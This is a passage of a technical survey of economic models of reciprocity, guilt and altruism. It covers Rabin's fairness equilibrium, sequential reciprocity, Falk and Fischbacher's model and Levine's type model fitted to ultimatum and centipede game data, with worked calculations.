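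Rabin's model assumes that emotions do not grow with the stakes, so a proposer feels no worse treated when an even split of $1 million is rejected than when an even split of $1 is. He calls this unrealistic and suggests multiplying the emotional term by a function that increases with the stakes, X. All the propositions still hold if this function grows more slowly than X at large stakes and does not shrink to zero at small ones. If resentment grew in proportion to the stakes, Proposition 5 would fail, because raising the stakes would no longer make people behave more selfishly.

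### What a monopolist can charge

In Rabin's monopoly example, a seller can produce a good at cost c, and a consumer values it at v. The seller names a price between c and v, and the consumer simultaneously chooses the highest price they will pay. If the consumer cared only about material payoffs, the seller could charge v and take all the gains from trade.

Suppose that both settle on a price z above c. The seller could have charged as little as c, which would have given the consumer v − c, while the equitable payoff is halfway between v − c and v − z. A price above z would have given the consumer nothing. The seller's kindness is therefore

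(c − z) / (2(v − c))

This is negative for every price above cost. If the consumer buys, their utility is v − z plus this negative number. If they refuse, the seller gets nothing, the consumer's kindness is −1, and the consumer's utility is 0. The consumer buys only if v − z is at least (z − c)/(2(v − c)).

If the gains from trade are S = v − c, the condition means that the seller can take at most a share 2S/(1 + 2S) of them. This is half of the gains when S is 1/2 and about 95 percent when S is 10. The highest price is always below v, but the seller's maximum share rises with S because the buyer gives up more by refusing to buy.

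The highest acceptable price also rises with the seller's cost. This fits Richard Thaler's finding that consumers will pay a high-cost firm more than a low-cost firm for the same product. But in the model, the consumer resents any price above cost, even one that leaves them nearly all the gains. Rabin acknowledges that people also judge prices by what a firm has charged before, which his model leaves out. He expects different assumptions about the available prices to change the exact numbers.

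Rabin applies the same method to employment. A worker chooses high or low effort while a firm simultaneously chooses a benefit to pay. If the revenue R from high effort is small enough, there is a fairness equilibrium in which the worker chooses high effort and the firm pays R/(1 + 4R). With R = 1/4, that is half the revenue. As R grows, the firm is more tempted to keep the money, and eventually the share it pays is too small to count as kind, so the worker has no reason to choose high effort.

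### Kindness requires a sacrifice

In this model, people can be kind only by giving something up, so the monopolist never feels any goodwill towards a consumer who buys, because buying also benefits the consumer.

A forced cooperator has only one option, so their kindness is zero and player 1 defects at any stakes. Rabin attributes this extreme result to leaving out unconditional altruism. He suggests replacing perceived kindness in the utility function with

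α + (1 − α) × perceived kindness

where α is between 0 and 1. Player 1 would then cooperate with a forced cooperator if α is at least 2X.

Baumann and Baumann found that the need for a sacrifice creates a problem even in an example that Rabin uses to motivate the model. In that example, described by Robyn Dawes and Richard Thaler, farmers near Ithaca, New York, leave vegetables on a roadside table next to a cash box with a small slit. Customers can steal the vegetables but not the cash, and enough of them pay to make the system worthwhile.

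In Baumann and Baumann's version, the farmer can sell at the roadside or at a market for the same price. If the stall costs the farmer 1 to build, then the farmer building it and the customer paying is a fairness equilibrium as long as X is at most about 1/20. If the stall costs nothing, this is not an equilibrium for any X, because the farmer gives nothing up, so the customer feels no goodwill and steals. Roadside selling might well be cheaper for a real farmer, since it cuts out the middleman.

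The size of the sacrifice makes no difference to kindness, as long as there is one. The farmer would score the full 1/2 for a stall that cost one cent, and zero for a stall that cost nothing.

### Existence and computation

Because kindness can jump like this, the 1989 existence theorem, which requires utilities to be continuous in beliefs, does not cover Rabin's model. The denominator of the kindness function can also cause jumps. In matching pennies, player 1 wins X from player 2 if their coins show the same side and loses X otherwise. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.51, player 2's expected payoff is −0.02X when player 1 shows heads and 0.02X when player 1 shows tails. Despite this small difference, showing heads has a kindness of −1/2 and showing tails 1/2. If the probability is exactly one half, both have a kindness of zero.

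Rabin kept this property because he wanted small matters to be capable of causing real offence. He also shows how to remove the jumps, for example by mixing the range of payoffs over the whole game into the denominator. An equilibrium then always exists, and his propositions still hold. He had found no game without an equilibrium under the original kindness function, and Baumann and Baumann report that they know of neither such a game nor a proof that none exists. They prove that the only fairness equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, so the jumps do not prevent an equilibrium in that game.

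That example also shows that an equilibrium may require randomisation. Rabin defines fairness equilibrium for randomised strategies but calculates his examples as if players could only choose single actions. Baumann and Baumann prove that this shortcut is valid for checking any candidate equilibrium, which need only be compared with single actions. With beliefs held fixed, the utility of randomising is the average of the utilities of the actions involved, so randomising can never beat the best single action.

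They use this to compute equilibria automatically. With beliefs fixed, the utility of each action is a multiple of X plus a constant, so comparing two actions means solving a linear inequality. Their Python program takes each pair of actions, finds all the values of X at which some player would want to switch, and removes them. The remaining values form a single interval, possibly empty, that includes any endpoint above zero. Rabin writes that mutual cooperation requires X to be less than 1/4, but at exactly 1/4 the players are indifferent, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium.

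The shortcut does not find equilibria in which players randomise. To find these, Baumann and Baumann search a grid of probabilities, which misses any equilibrium between the grid points. In the prisoner's dilemma, they find equilibria in which both players cooperate with probability above one half, each at a single value of X.

A short calculation explains the pattern. If both cooperate with probability p, perceived kindness is p − 1/2, while cooperating costs (1 + p)X on average. The players are indifferent if these are equal, which means that

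p = (1/2 + X) / (1 − X)

At X = 1/7, for example, both cooperate with probability 3/4. Every X below 1/4 therefore has such an equilibrium as well as mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If the players commonly expect cooperation with a probability above p, both want to cooperate, and if below p, both want to defect.

### What a player believes after deviating

Beckmann objects to the equilibrium concept. When payoffs depend on beliefs, we can't tell whether a player would gain by deviating alone until we know what everyone would believe in that case. Assuming the players are rational does not help, because what is rational depends on the payoffs.

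Rabin keeps both beliefs at their equilibrium values when a player considers deviating, as Baumann and Baumann emphasise. Beckmann misreads him as assuming that beliefs change along with the deviation, so that players evaluate each alternative as if everyone had expected it.

The hostile equilibrium depends on holding beliefs fixed when a player considers switching. Suppose instead that player 1 evaluates leaving the opera for the boxing as if both players had expected to meet at the boxing. Perceived kindness would be 0 instead of −1, and the utility of boxing would be X instead of X − 1. Player 1 would switch at any stakes, so the hostile equilibrium would not exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, the result is the same whether or not beliefs are held fixed, because perceived kindness does not depend on what the other player expected.

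Keeping beliefs fixed makes sense when players move simultaneously, because player 2 learns of player 1's change of plan too late to respond. Player 2's reasons for going to the boxing are therefore the same as before, and so is player 1's opinion of those reasons. This argument does not explain how the two came to expect hostility, but ordinary game theory has the same difficulty whenever a game has several equilibria.

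Beckmann also doubts that people would be grateful for help if they knew that the helper was only maximising utility. We tend to admire people who cooperate on principle more than people who cooperate because they have worked out that it benefits them. But Rabin's players respond to material sacrifices, and a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2X, even if goodwill makes up for the loss. Experiments could test whether people care why someone made a sacrifice.

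### Groups, private information and games in turns

The model covers two players who move simultaneously and know each other's payoffs, so it does not strictly apply to most of the public goods experiments that motivated it. In a larger group, a player may feel grateful to some members and angry with others, but a contribution to the common pool benefits them all. Rabin leaves open whether such a player would contribute to reward the generous members or hold back to punish the rest.

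If players do not know each other's payoffs, they cannot always tell kindness from self-interest. A driver who gives a stranger a lift has made a sacrifice if it meant a detour, but not if the driver wanted company.

Games played in turns raise a different problem, because an early move can change what the other player wants. Ignoring this leads to poor predictions in the ultimatum game. Baumann and Baumann analyse a version in which the responder must accept or reject without seeing the offer. The only fairness equilibrium without randomisation is that the proposer offers nothing and the responder rejects, whereas real proposers are far more generous. The responder gives up nothing by accepting a positive offer, so accepting does not count as kind, and the proposer has no reason to be generous. The responder, expecting to get nothing, prefers to punish the proposer.

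Letting the responder react to the offer can change this. Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed equilibria for an ultimatum game played in turns, with a utility function that also rewards players for matching each other's kindness or unkindness. They gave each player a separate sensitivity to reciprocity. With both sensitivities set to 1, the equilibrium with the highest total utility was a fair offer that the responder accepts, leaving each player with 5. Rabin called an extension to games in turns essential for applied work. He wondered whether a first mover could force the other player to feel goodwill, and described a partnership in which his model rules out cooperation that seems plausible.

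## Games played in turns: updated beliefs, reciprocity and guilt

The cooperation that Rabin's model rules out in his partnership example is for one partner to trust the other, who then shares. The first could instead dissolve the partnership, and the second could grab. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, analyse the same problem in a small trust game:

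- If the investor holds on to the money, both players get 0.
- If the investor sends it and the trustee returns some, both get 1.
- If the investor sends it and the trustee keeps everything, the investor loses 1 and the trustee gets 3.

Suppose both players expect the investor to send and the trustee to return. The investor then expects holding to give each player 0 and sending to give each 1. Holding is wasteful, so the equitable payoff excludes it and equals 1. Sending gives the trustee exactly that, so its kindness is zero, since an investor who expects to profit gives nothing up. The trustee therefore feels no goodwill and keeps the money, because 3 is more than 1. A selfish investor who foresees this holds.

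Rabin suggested that people may also want to reward trust. Later authors either changed the definition of kindness or turned to a different emotion. They also had to deal with the order of moves, since in most experiments the second mover sees the first mover's choice before acting.

### Why initial beliefs are not enough

The difficulty arises in a prisoner's dilemma played in turns. A firm pays a high or a low wage. A worker sees the wage and then chooses high or low effort. The firm's payoff is listed first.

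| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High wage | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Low wage | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

One can apply Rabin's model by treating the players as if they chose complete plans simultaneously. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) point out in *A theory of sequential reciprocity* that, at low stakes, this allows an equilibrium in which the firm pays the high wage and the worker plans high effort whatever the wage. It is implausible that a worker would reward a low wage with high effort, but the equilibrium holds because the firm never pays the low wage, so the worker never has to respond to it.

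Requiring the worker's choice to be optimal after every wage does not help if only initial beliefs affect her utility. She believed at the start that the firm was kind, and if that belief still determined her feelings after a low wage, she would want to repay a kindness that she can see she did not receive.

### Sequential reciprocity

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore let players revise their opinions of each other. Whenever play reaches a new point, everyone takes the moves that led there as deliberate and keeps their earlier beliefs about everything else. A worker who was certain of a high wage and gets a low one concludes that the firm meant to pay it, and not that it made a mistake. At each point she maximises

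material payoff + Y × own kindness × perceived kindness

where Y is zero or more and measures her sensitivity to reciprocity. Kindness is the payoff given minus the equitable payoff, in money, without Rabin's division by the range. She works out both kindness terms afresh from the beliefs she holds at that point.

In a sequential reciprocity equilibrium, initial beliefs are correct and each choice is best given the player's current beliefs and her own plans for every other point in the game. The definition tests one choice at a time because feelings can change during play, so a player might want to commit to a sequence of moves that she would later abandon.

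Take the worker after a high wage, and let p be the probability that she thinks the firm attached to high effort. The firm then meant to give her p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p. A low wage would have given her 0, because she would have responded with low effort. The equitable payoff is half of 2 − p, so the firm's perceived kindness is 1 − p/2. Her own kindness is 1 if she works hard and −1 if she does not, which gives her these utilities:

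- High effort: 1 + Y(1 − p/2)
- Low effort: 2 − Y(1 − p/2)

After a high wage, the worker chooses high effort if Y(2 − p) is at least 1. A firm that counts on high effort intends to give her less than one that expects nothing back, so she feels less goodwill toward it. In equilibrium, p must equal the actual probability that she works hard. She therefore always works hard if Y is above 1, never does if Y is below 1/2, and does so with probability 2 − 1/Y in between. After a low wage, she chooses low effort at any Y, because both resentment and material interest favor it.

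If the worker's Y is above 1, even a selfish firm pays the high wage, so the model produces the gift exchange that Rabin's model rules out. If the firm's own Y is also above 1, there is a second equilibrium with a low wage. The firm believes that the worker expects a low wage and plans to respond with low effort. It regards this as unkind and retaliates by paying the low wage, although a high wage would earn it 1 instead of 0.

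Rabin asked whether a player can force another to feel goodwill. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find that this can happen in a centipede game where passing lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the game has an even number of moves M and the last mover's sensitivity Y is above 2/M, the only equilibrium is for both players to pass every time. Even a selfish opponent passes, because the last mover then sees him as kind. The required sensitivity is lower in longer games, since the opponent has passed more often by the end. Rabin proved that in his model every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, but this result does not carry over to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model.

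The model works less well when stakes change. In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, an earlier version of the paper, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998) note that multiplying two kindness terms in dollars gives dollars squared. So if all payoffs rise tenfold, the material part of utility rises tenfold and the reciprocity part rises a hundredfold. A worker with a Y of 0.2 would choose low effort at the payoffs in the table and high effort at ten times those payoffs. Rabin assumed instead that people act less on such feelings when doing so costs them more. Taking the square root of the product would make the stakes irrelevant, but it complicates the calculations, so Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger kept the simple form and suggested choosing Y to suit the monetary unit.

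The model also covers groups, with one reciprocity term in a player's utility for each other player and a Y that can differ between them. This gives an answer to Rabin's question about someone who is grateful to some members of a group and angry with others. In the four-person public goods game with a return of 0.75, a token costs its owner 0.25 and raises her kindness to each of the others by 0.75. She contributes if the sum of Y × perceived kindness over the other three is above one third, so her gratitude towards some players can offset her anger at others.

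Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prove that an equilibrium always exists. Backward induction cannot establish this, because one cannot solve the branches of the game separately. The worker's opinion of a high wage depends on what she would have done after a low one. Their proof instead applies a fixed-point theorem to the choices at all points of the game at once.

The proof would fail with Rabin's ratio. Suppose a first mover can make a gift worth 2 to a second mover, who then either keeps it or gives it up to benefit him. With the ratio, the gift's kindness is 1/2 if he thinks she might keep it and zero if he is certain she will give it up. If she is sensitive enough to kindness, a kindness of 1/2 makes her give it up for certain. In equilibrium he would expect this, so the gift's kindness would be zero and she would rather keep it, which means that no equilibrium exists. Without the ratio,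 the gift's kindness falls smoothly as he becomes more confident that she will give it up.

### Intentions and outcomes together

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger leave out any concern for how equal the outcome is. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, combine intentions with a concern for equality. They asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine another person dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate the division from −100 for most unkind to +100 for most kind. On average, students rated getting 2 francs at −71.9 if the other person could have chosen any split in whole francs, and at −31.5 if no other split was possible. They rated getting 8 francs at 62.0 with a free choice and 41.1 without. Intentions affected the ratings, but students still rated forced outcomes as kind or unkind. The ratings changed from negative to positive at the equal split.

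Falk and Fischbacher turn these answers into a formula:

perceived kindness = (my payoff − the other's payoff) × intention factor

When a player comes out ahead, the intention factor is 1 if the other player could have given her less. When she comes out behind, it is 1 if the other player could have given her more. Otherwise the factor is ε, a personal trait between 0 and 1. Someone with an ε of 0 cares only about intentions, and someone with an ε of 1 only about outcomes. A player multiplies perceived kindness by how much her move changes the other's expected payoff, and then by ρ, her sensitivity to reciprocity.

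This model keeps the 1989 rule that only initial beliefs enter utility. It avoids the forgiving-worker problem by calculating kindness separately at each decision point, using the payoffs the players expect from there on. An equilibrium can fail to exist because the intention factor jumps, but a small technical change to the factor guarantees one.

The difference between the two models is easiest to see in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no move. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the dictator gives nothing, because a recipient who has no move cannot be kind. In Falk and Fischbacher's, the dictator dislikes being ahead even though nobody intended it, and gives a share of (1 − 1/(ερ))/2 if ερ is above 1. With ερ = 2, the share is a quarter.

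### Predictions in the ultimatum and trust games

Consider an ultimatum game over a sum of 1. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, a responder accepts any offer of at least half. She accepts a smaller offer c with probability

c / (ρ(1 − 2c)(1 − c))

or for certain if this exceeds 1. With ρ = 2, she accepts an offer of 0.2 about 21 percent of the time, and the smallest offer she is sure to accept is about 0.36. She never rejects a positive offer for certain, because a proposer who expects rejection does not expect to end up ahead of her, so his offer does not count as unkind. If a random device makes the offer, one replaces ρ with ερ. With an ε of 0.2, she would then accept the offer of 0.2 every time.

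In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the responder also considers what the proposer expected, but this may lead her to reject a fair offer. The proposer could have given her anything from 0 to 1, so the equitable payoff is 1/2. If she thinks he expected her to reject, she believes he meant to give her nothing and sees his kindness as −1/2. Rejecting an offer x costs her x and lowers his payoff by 1 − x, which is worth Y(1 − x)/2 to her. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger conclude that she is certain to accept only offers above Y/(2 + Y), which is 2/3 when Y = 4.

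If she thinks he expected her to accept, his kindness is x − 1/2, and she accepts if x is at least Y(1 − x)(1/2 − x). With Y = 4, this again means offers of about 0.36 or more. For offers between 0.36 and two thirds, the same responder may accept or reject, depending on what both players expect. In one equilibrium, a selfish proposer has to offer two thirds. Falk and Fischbacher note in their summary of the experiments that proposers practically never offer more than half, so this is a serious weakness of the model unless there is a reason to discard such equilibria.

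In the trust game, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model allows trust because it counts fewer options as wasteful. Rabin discards an option if another one is better given what the player expects. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger discard it only if another option is at least as good for everyone whatever the other players do, and better for someone in some case. Holding is not wasteful by this test, since an investor who sends may lose 1. So even when the investor is sure of a return, the trustee's equitable payoff is 1/2 and sending has a kindness of 1/2. Returning gives the trustee 1 + Y/2 and keeping gives her 3 − Y/2, so she returns if Y is at least 2.

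In Falk and Fischbacher's model, the trustee never returns the money with certainty. If the investor is sure she will return it, he expects them to get 1 each, so his kindness is zero and she keeps the money. If he instead expects her to return it with probability p < 1, he expects her to come out ahead by 4(1 − p), and she regards his sending the money as kind. She is indifferent between returning and keeping it when p = 1 − 1/(4ρ). With ρ = 1, she returns it three times in four, and the investor gains 0.5 on average by sending. The model therefore allows a good deal of trust, as long as the investor has some doubt that she will return the money.

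### Guilt and forward induction

Guilt can sustain trust without anyone being kind. In *Dynamic psychological games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a trust game in which Ann gets 1 if she does not trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives each of them 2, or grab, which gives him 4 and her nothing.

Let α be the probability Ann initially assigns to Bob sharing. She expects 2α from trusting, so Bob lets her down by that amount if he grabs. As with the taxi passenger, guilt reduces his utility by θ for each dollar of shortfall. With θ = 2.5, grabbing gives Bob 4 − 5α. He does not know α, so he uses β, his estimate of α after Ann has trusted him. Sharing gives him 2 and grabbing gives him 4 − 5β, so he shares if β is above 2/5. It makes no difference to him whether Ann trusted him out of goodwill or for profit.

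There is also an equilibrium in which Ann does not trust Bob because she is sure he would grab. If she surprised him by trusting, and he still thought she expected nothing, he would grab without guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's version of sequential equilibrium permits this because it treats an unexpected move as a mistake that reveals nothing about a player's beliefs.

Bob might instead conclude that Ann trusted him for a reason. This is the idea behind psychological forward induction:

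1. Ann can have 1 for certain, and trusting gives her 2α on average. If she is rational and trusts Bob, α must be at least 1/2.
2. Bob can work this out, so β is at least 1/2, even if he is unsure of the exact value of α.
3. Grabbing therefore gives him at most 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. He prefers to share and get 2.
4. Ann can work this out too, so she trusts him and is certain that he will share.
5. Bob realises this, and β rises to 1. Grabbing would now give him −1.

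The argument yields a single prediction without assuming equilibrium. It requires β to be Bob's updated belief, because his estimate before Ann moved could have been anything.

The argument also needs strong guilt. Grabbing gives Bob 4 − 2θβ in general, and step 3 works only if θ is above 2. With θ = 1.5 and β = 1/2, grabbing would give him 2.5. Trusting and sharing is still an equilibrium, but forward induction no longer rules out distrust. Bob must also be confident that Ann is rational and cares about her own payoff, and Ann must know how prone to guilt he is.

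### The restrictions that Battigalli and Dufwenberg lift

The framework of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti cannot express this argument. Battigalli and Dufwenberg remove four of its restrictions:

- **Initial beliefs only.** They let utility depend on beliefs that players update during the game, such as β.
- **Own beliefs only.** They let other people's beliefs matter directly. An unemployed woman may care what her neighbour concludes about her from how hard she looks for work. This can also simplify a model: one can write Bob's guilt in terms of α itself and let him average over the values he thinks possible, and his choices stay the same.
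- **No role for plans.** They let utility depend on what players intended to do, beyond how the game ends. Suppose that Ann could destroy the surplus after Bob shares. If she had planned to, she expected nothing, so he does not let her down by grabbing.
- **Equilibrium only.** They also analyse what players can deduce if each is rational, believes that the others are, and so on. This covers forward induction.

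### The paradox of trust

Isoni and Sugden accept that guilt can explain trust, but they ask whether reciprocity can. They imagine an investor who always sends and a trustee who always returns, and both know this. They also suppose that the trustee would not always choose the split of 1 each if she could pick between the two splits without any move by the investor. Equality and unconditional altruism therefore cannot explain why she returns, so she must be responding to the investor's decision to send.

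This situation is not an equilibrium in Rabin's model, in Falk and Fischbacher's, or in a later model by Gary Charness and Rabin, in which players withdraw goodwill from people who behave badly but never add any for people who behave well. Isoni and Sugden call this the paradox of trust, which arises because an act can fail to be kind when the person doing it expects to benefit.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model avoids the paradox, but Isoni and Sugden argue that its definition of waste has odd consequences. They vary what happens if the trustee keeps the money, while both players remain certain that the investor will send and the trustee will return.

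| Investor's payoff if the trustee keeps | Trustee's payoff if she keeps | Kindness of sending (2004 model) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the trustee does best by returning, and the investor gains whatever the trustee does. The rows differ only in the trustee's fallback, which is better in the last row but which she does not use. It is hard to see why a better fallback should make the investor less kind.

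Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, acknowledge the flaw and correct it. Under their revised definition, an option is wasteful if another option gives the person choosing at least as much whatever the others do, and sometimes more. Holding is then wasteful in both of the last two rows, so sending is neutral in both. In the original game the investor may lose by sending, so holding is not wasteful and sending is still kind. They know of no other game in which the revision matters.

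They also defend their approach against Rabin's by pointing out that experiments support gift exchange between firms and workers, which Rabin's definition cannot produce when only the worker cares about reciprocity. This shows that his model leaves something out, but the missing motive could be guilt, so the experiments are not strong evidence for their definition of kindness.

The wage game provides a better argument. In Rabin's model, a firm that pays a high wage is kind if it thinks the chance of high effort is just below one half, and neutral if it thinks the chance is just above. It is odd that such a small change in expectations should decide whether the firm is kind. They add that we consider our friends kind even though our friends enjoy the friendship and expect to keep benefiting from it.

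Finally, they question the beliefs that Rabin's model uses to evaluate holding. The model treats holding as wasteful because the investor expects a return. But an investor who held would be departing from the equilibrium, so it is doubtful that we should judge him by the beliefs he would have in equilibrium.

Isoni and Sugden find it plausible that a worker would instead see a high wage as "a sophisticated strategy for increasing profit" and feel no obligation to sacrifice anything in return. Both sides rely on intuition, and people may well differ. If many workers think this way, Rabin's model correctly identifies a way for mutually beneficial deals to fail.

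Isoni and Sugden think that trust involves a different kind of reciprocity, in which people do their part in a mutually beneficial practice if others do theirs. They adapt a model that Sugden proposed in 1984. Two players can each put 2 units into a common account, one after the other, and each unit pays 0.75 to each player. If only one contributes, that player loses 0.5 and the other gains 1.5. If both contribute, each gains 1. Each player must make the contribution that would be best if both made it, but only if the other does so too. Once the first player has contributed, the second must therefore match it, even if the first contributed purely for gain, because the point of cooperating is that both benefit.

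Levine's model has a similar paradox, although its players respond to each other's character rather than intentions. If the trustee was already certain that the investor would send money, she learns nothing new about him when he does, so she has no more reason to return any than if he had made no choice.

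## Altruistic and spiteful types: Levine's model and its fit to experiments

In Levine's model, an investor earns goodwill by being a kind person, whatever he intended by a particular move. Each player has a type, which is a number between −1 (very spiteful) and 1 (very altruistic). The utility of player i is

own payoff + the sum, over all opponents j, of [(a_i + λa_j) / (1 + λ)] × j's payoff

Here a_i is the player's own type, a_j is the opponent's, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for everyone. The weight on an opponent's payoff is an average of the two types, in which the player's own type counts for more unless λ is 1. If λ is 0, the opponent's type has no effect and the model reduces to fixed-weight altruism.

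Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight between −1 and 1, so nobody values another person's dollar as much as their own. The weight applies to the opponent's money rather than their total utility, which avoids the endless chain of beliefs that arises when each person's utility depends on the other's.

### Actions as evidence of character

Because types are fixed in advance, the standard theorems about sequential equilibrium apply to the model without change. A move affects an opponent's feelings only through what it reveals about the player's type. If spiteful people are more likely than altruists to demand most of the money in the ultimatum game, a responder who faces such a demand lowers her estimate of the proposer's altruism and puts less weight on his payoff. She may then reject a split that she would have accepted from someone she knew to be generous. The proposer can also learn from the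 response. Only fairly altruistic people accept a very large demand, so a proposer whose demand is accepted has taken money from someone fairly altruistic. This makes large demands less attractive to an altruist.

Levine preferred to model players as caring about their opponents' character rather than about whether their opponents play fairly. Models of fair play need a definition of a fair amount. Ledyard's model left this amount undefined, while Rabin's used the midpoint of a range of payoffs. Levine argues that no obvious notion of fairness applies to all games, and that his model does not need one. It needs a distribution of types instead, and he requires the same distribution to work in every game to give the theory some content.

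Levine also assumes that players treat money returned to the experimenter as thrown away. Otherwise, a responder who rejects an offer would be giving the experimenter a gift.

### Fitting the ultimatum game

Levine used data from ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues had run in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. He took only the last of ten rounds, after players had time to learn. He rescaled the sums to $10 and sorted the 130 demands into three groups, then assumed that there are three types and that each makes a different demand.

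| Proposer demands | Share of proposers | Accepted | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 37 of 37 | altruistic |
| $6 | 52% | 55 of 67 | normal |
| $7 | 20% | 17 of 26 | spiteful |

Some features of the data follow from the model whatever the distribution of types. A responder with a weight above −1 gains by accepting whenever she gets at least as much as the proposer, so she accepts any demand of $5 or less. The model therefore predicts that no proposer demands less than $5, and only one of the 130 did, demanding $4.75.

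Responders come from the same population as proposers, so the shares in the table also apply to them. If only the spiteful reject a $6 demand, 80 percent of responders accept it, which is close to the observed 82 percent. Responders accepted 65 percent of $7 demands. Altruists account for 28 of those points, and the other 37 must come from about seven in ten of the normal type. Since some normal responders accept and others reject, they must be indifferent between the two.

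This indifference is the basis of Levine's proof that λ cannot be 0. With a fixed weight a, a normal responder who faces a $7 demand gets 3 + 7a from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so a must be −3/7. The normal type must also prefer to demand $6 when proposing:

- Demanding $6 gives 0.80 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = $3.43.
- Demanding $7 gives 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = $3.71.

A normal proposer would therefore demand $7, which contradicts the assumption that normal types demand $6. People spiteful enough to reject so often would also make greedier demands than proposers actually made.

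The proof depends heavily on a few observations. The contradiction requires responders to accept more than 60 percent of $7 demands. They accepted 17 of 26, or 65 percent, and two fewer acceptances would have removed the contradiction. Levine reports that he tried several other distributions of fixed weights and none fit, but he gives no details.

Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum Bargaining Behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States*, did explain the main features of the same experiments with a linear combination of the two players' payoffs and uncertainty about payoffs. But they too found that the weight players put on each other's earnings differed between the two roles, whereas a fixed trait should not depend on the role a person plays. Responders put a negative weight on proposers' earnings in all four countries. Proposers put a negative weight on responders' earnings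 in the United States and Slovenia, but maximised their own expected earnings in Israel and Japan.

A positive λ reduces the conflict because a $7 demand reveals a spiteful proposer. The normal responder still needs a weight of −3/7 on his payoff to be willing to reject, but part of that weight now comes from his type. With λ = 0.45 and a spiteful type of −0.9, her own type need only be about −0.22, since (−0.22 − 0.45 × 0.9)/1.45 is −0.43. When she proposes, she faces responders who are nicer on average, so she feels less spite and is content to demand $6. At Levine's final parameters, however, a $6 demand is worth only slightly more to her than a $7 demand, about $4.27 compared with $4.25.

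The data do not determine the parameters exactly. Levine proves that λ must lie between 0.22 and 0.58, the normal type between −0.30 and −0.10, and the spiteful type below −0.73. He chose 0.45, −0.22 and −0.9, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. The ultimatum game gives very little information about the altruists, and values from 0.10 to 0.90 all fit. He later settled on 0.29 using the centipede game. These parameters imply the following weights on an opponent whose type is known:

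| | Altruistic opponent | Normal opponent | Spiteful opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic player | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal player | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful player | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

An altruist is mildly spiteful towards a spiteful person, but a normal player never feels any goodwill, even towards an altruist.

The same parameters allow other equilibria, including one in which every proposer demands $7 and another in which every proposer demands $8. In both, altruistic and normal responders accept and spiteful ones reject. When everyone makes the same demand, responders learn nothing about the proposer from it, so the weight a normal responder puts on his payoff stays at about −0.22. Accepting an $8 demand then gives her about 2 − 0.22 × 8 = 0.24, which is more than the zero she gets by rejecting, while accepting a $9 demand would give her about −1. Levine rules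 out equilibria in which everyone demands $5, $6, $9 or $10, but he expects others in which different types make different demands. Proposers did not behave as either the $7 or the $8 equilibrium implies, and the model does not explain why.

### A test on the centipede game

Levine had so far only fitted parameters to observations, so he tested the model by applying the same parameters to McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game. In the last five of its ten rounds, 92 percent of first players passed at the first move. Among players who reached the second, third and fourth moves, 51, 25 and 18 percent passed, respectively.

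He used part of these data for calibration. At player 1's second move, 25 percent passed, which is close to the 28 percent of altruists in the population, so he assumed that exactly the altruists pass there. Player 2 then knows at the last move that she faces an altruist. Only some of the altruistic player 2s pass, so they must be indifferent between taking, which gives the players $3.20 and $0.80, and passing, which gives them $1.60 and $6.40. If w is an altruist's weight on another altruist, then

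3.20 + 0.80w = 1.60 + 6.40w

and w is 2/7, or about 0.29. This fixed the last parameter, so he could test the model on the three earlier moves. The table shows the utility of the type whose choice is in question at each move.

| Move | Type | Taking | Passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's second | normal | $1.55 | $1.40 |
| Player 2's first | normal | $0.76 | $0.85 |
| Player 1's first | spiteful | $0.33 | $0.49 |

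Normal types should take at player 1's second move, as Levine had assumed. At player 2's first move, some normal types pass and others take, so they should be indifferent, but passing is better by 9 cents. Even a spiteful player should pass at the game's first move, yet 8 percent of first players took the money.

Levine measures the misfit by how much players lose, on average, by not making the choices that are best for them under the model. He puts this loss at about 1.5 cents per player per game, compared with 14.5 cents if everyone is assumed to be selfish. The loss under selfishness is large because opponents pass so often that a selfish player should pass at every move except the last. The losses in Levine's table add up to about 2.2 cents, apparently because the 1.5-cent figure leaves out the first move, but the model still fits much better than selfishness.

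The test is limited because Levine calculates each type's best choice using the rates at which opponents actually passed. He therefore checks whether choices are consistent with the model but does not predict the whole course of play. He also compares his model only with selfishness, and a mixture of fixed weights might fit well here too. The results are therefore evidence for a mixture of types but provide little evidence about λ.

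### Where altruism makes no difference

The estimates imply that hardly anyone is selfish, but models with selfish players predict behaviour in many experimental markets very well. Levine therefore had to show that his model makes the same predictions in those markets. In a market game that Roth and colleagues also ran, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. If everyone is selfish, the price should be $9.95 or $10, and it had reached that level by the seventh round.

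Suppose that a buyer who bids x wins with probability p and puts weight b on everyone else's payoff. If she wins, she gets 10 − x and the seller gets x. If she loses, someone else buys the object and the others share the $10 gain. Her expected utility is

p(10 − x + bx) + (1 − p) × 10b = 10b + (1 − b) × p(10 − x)

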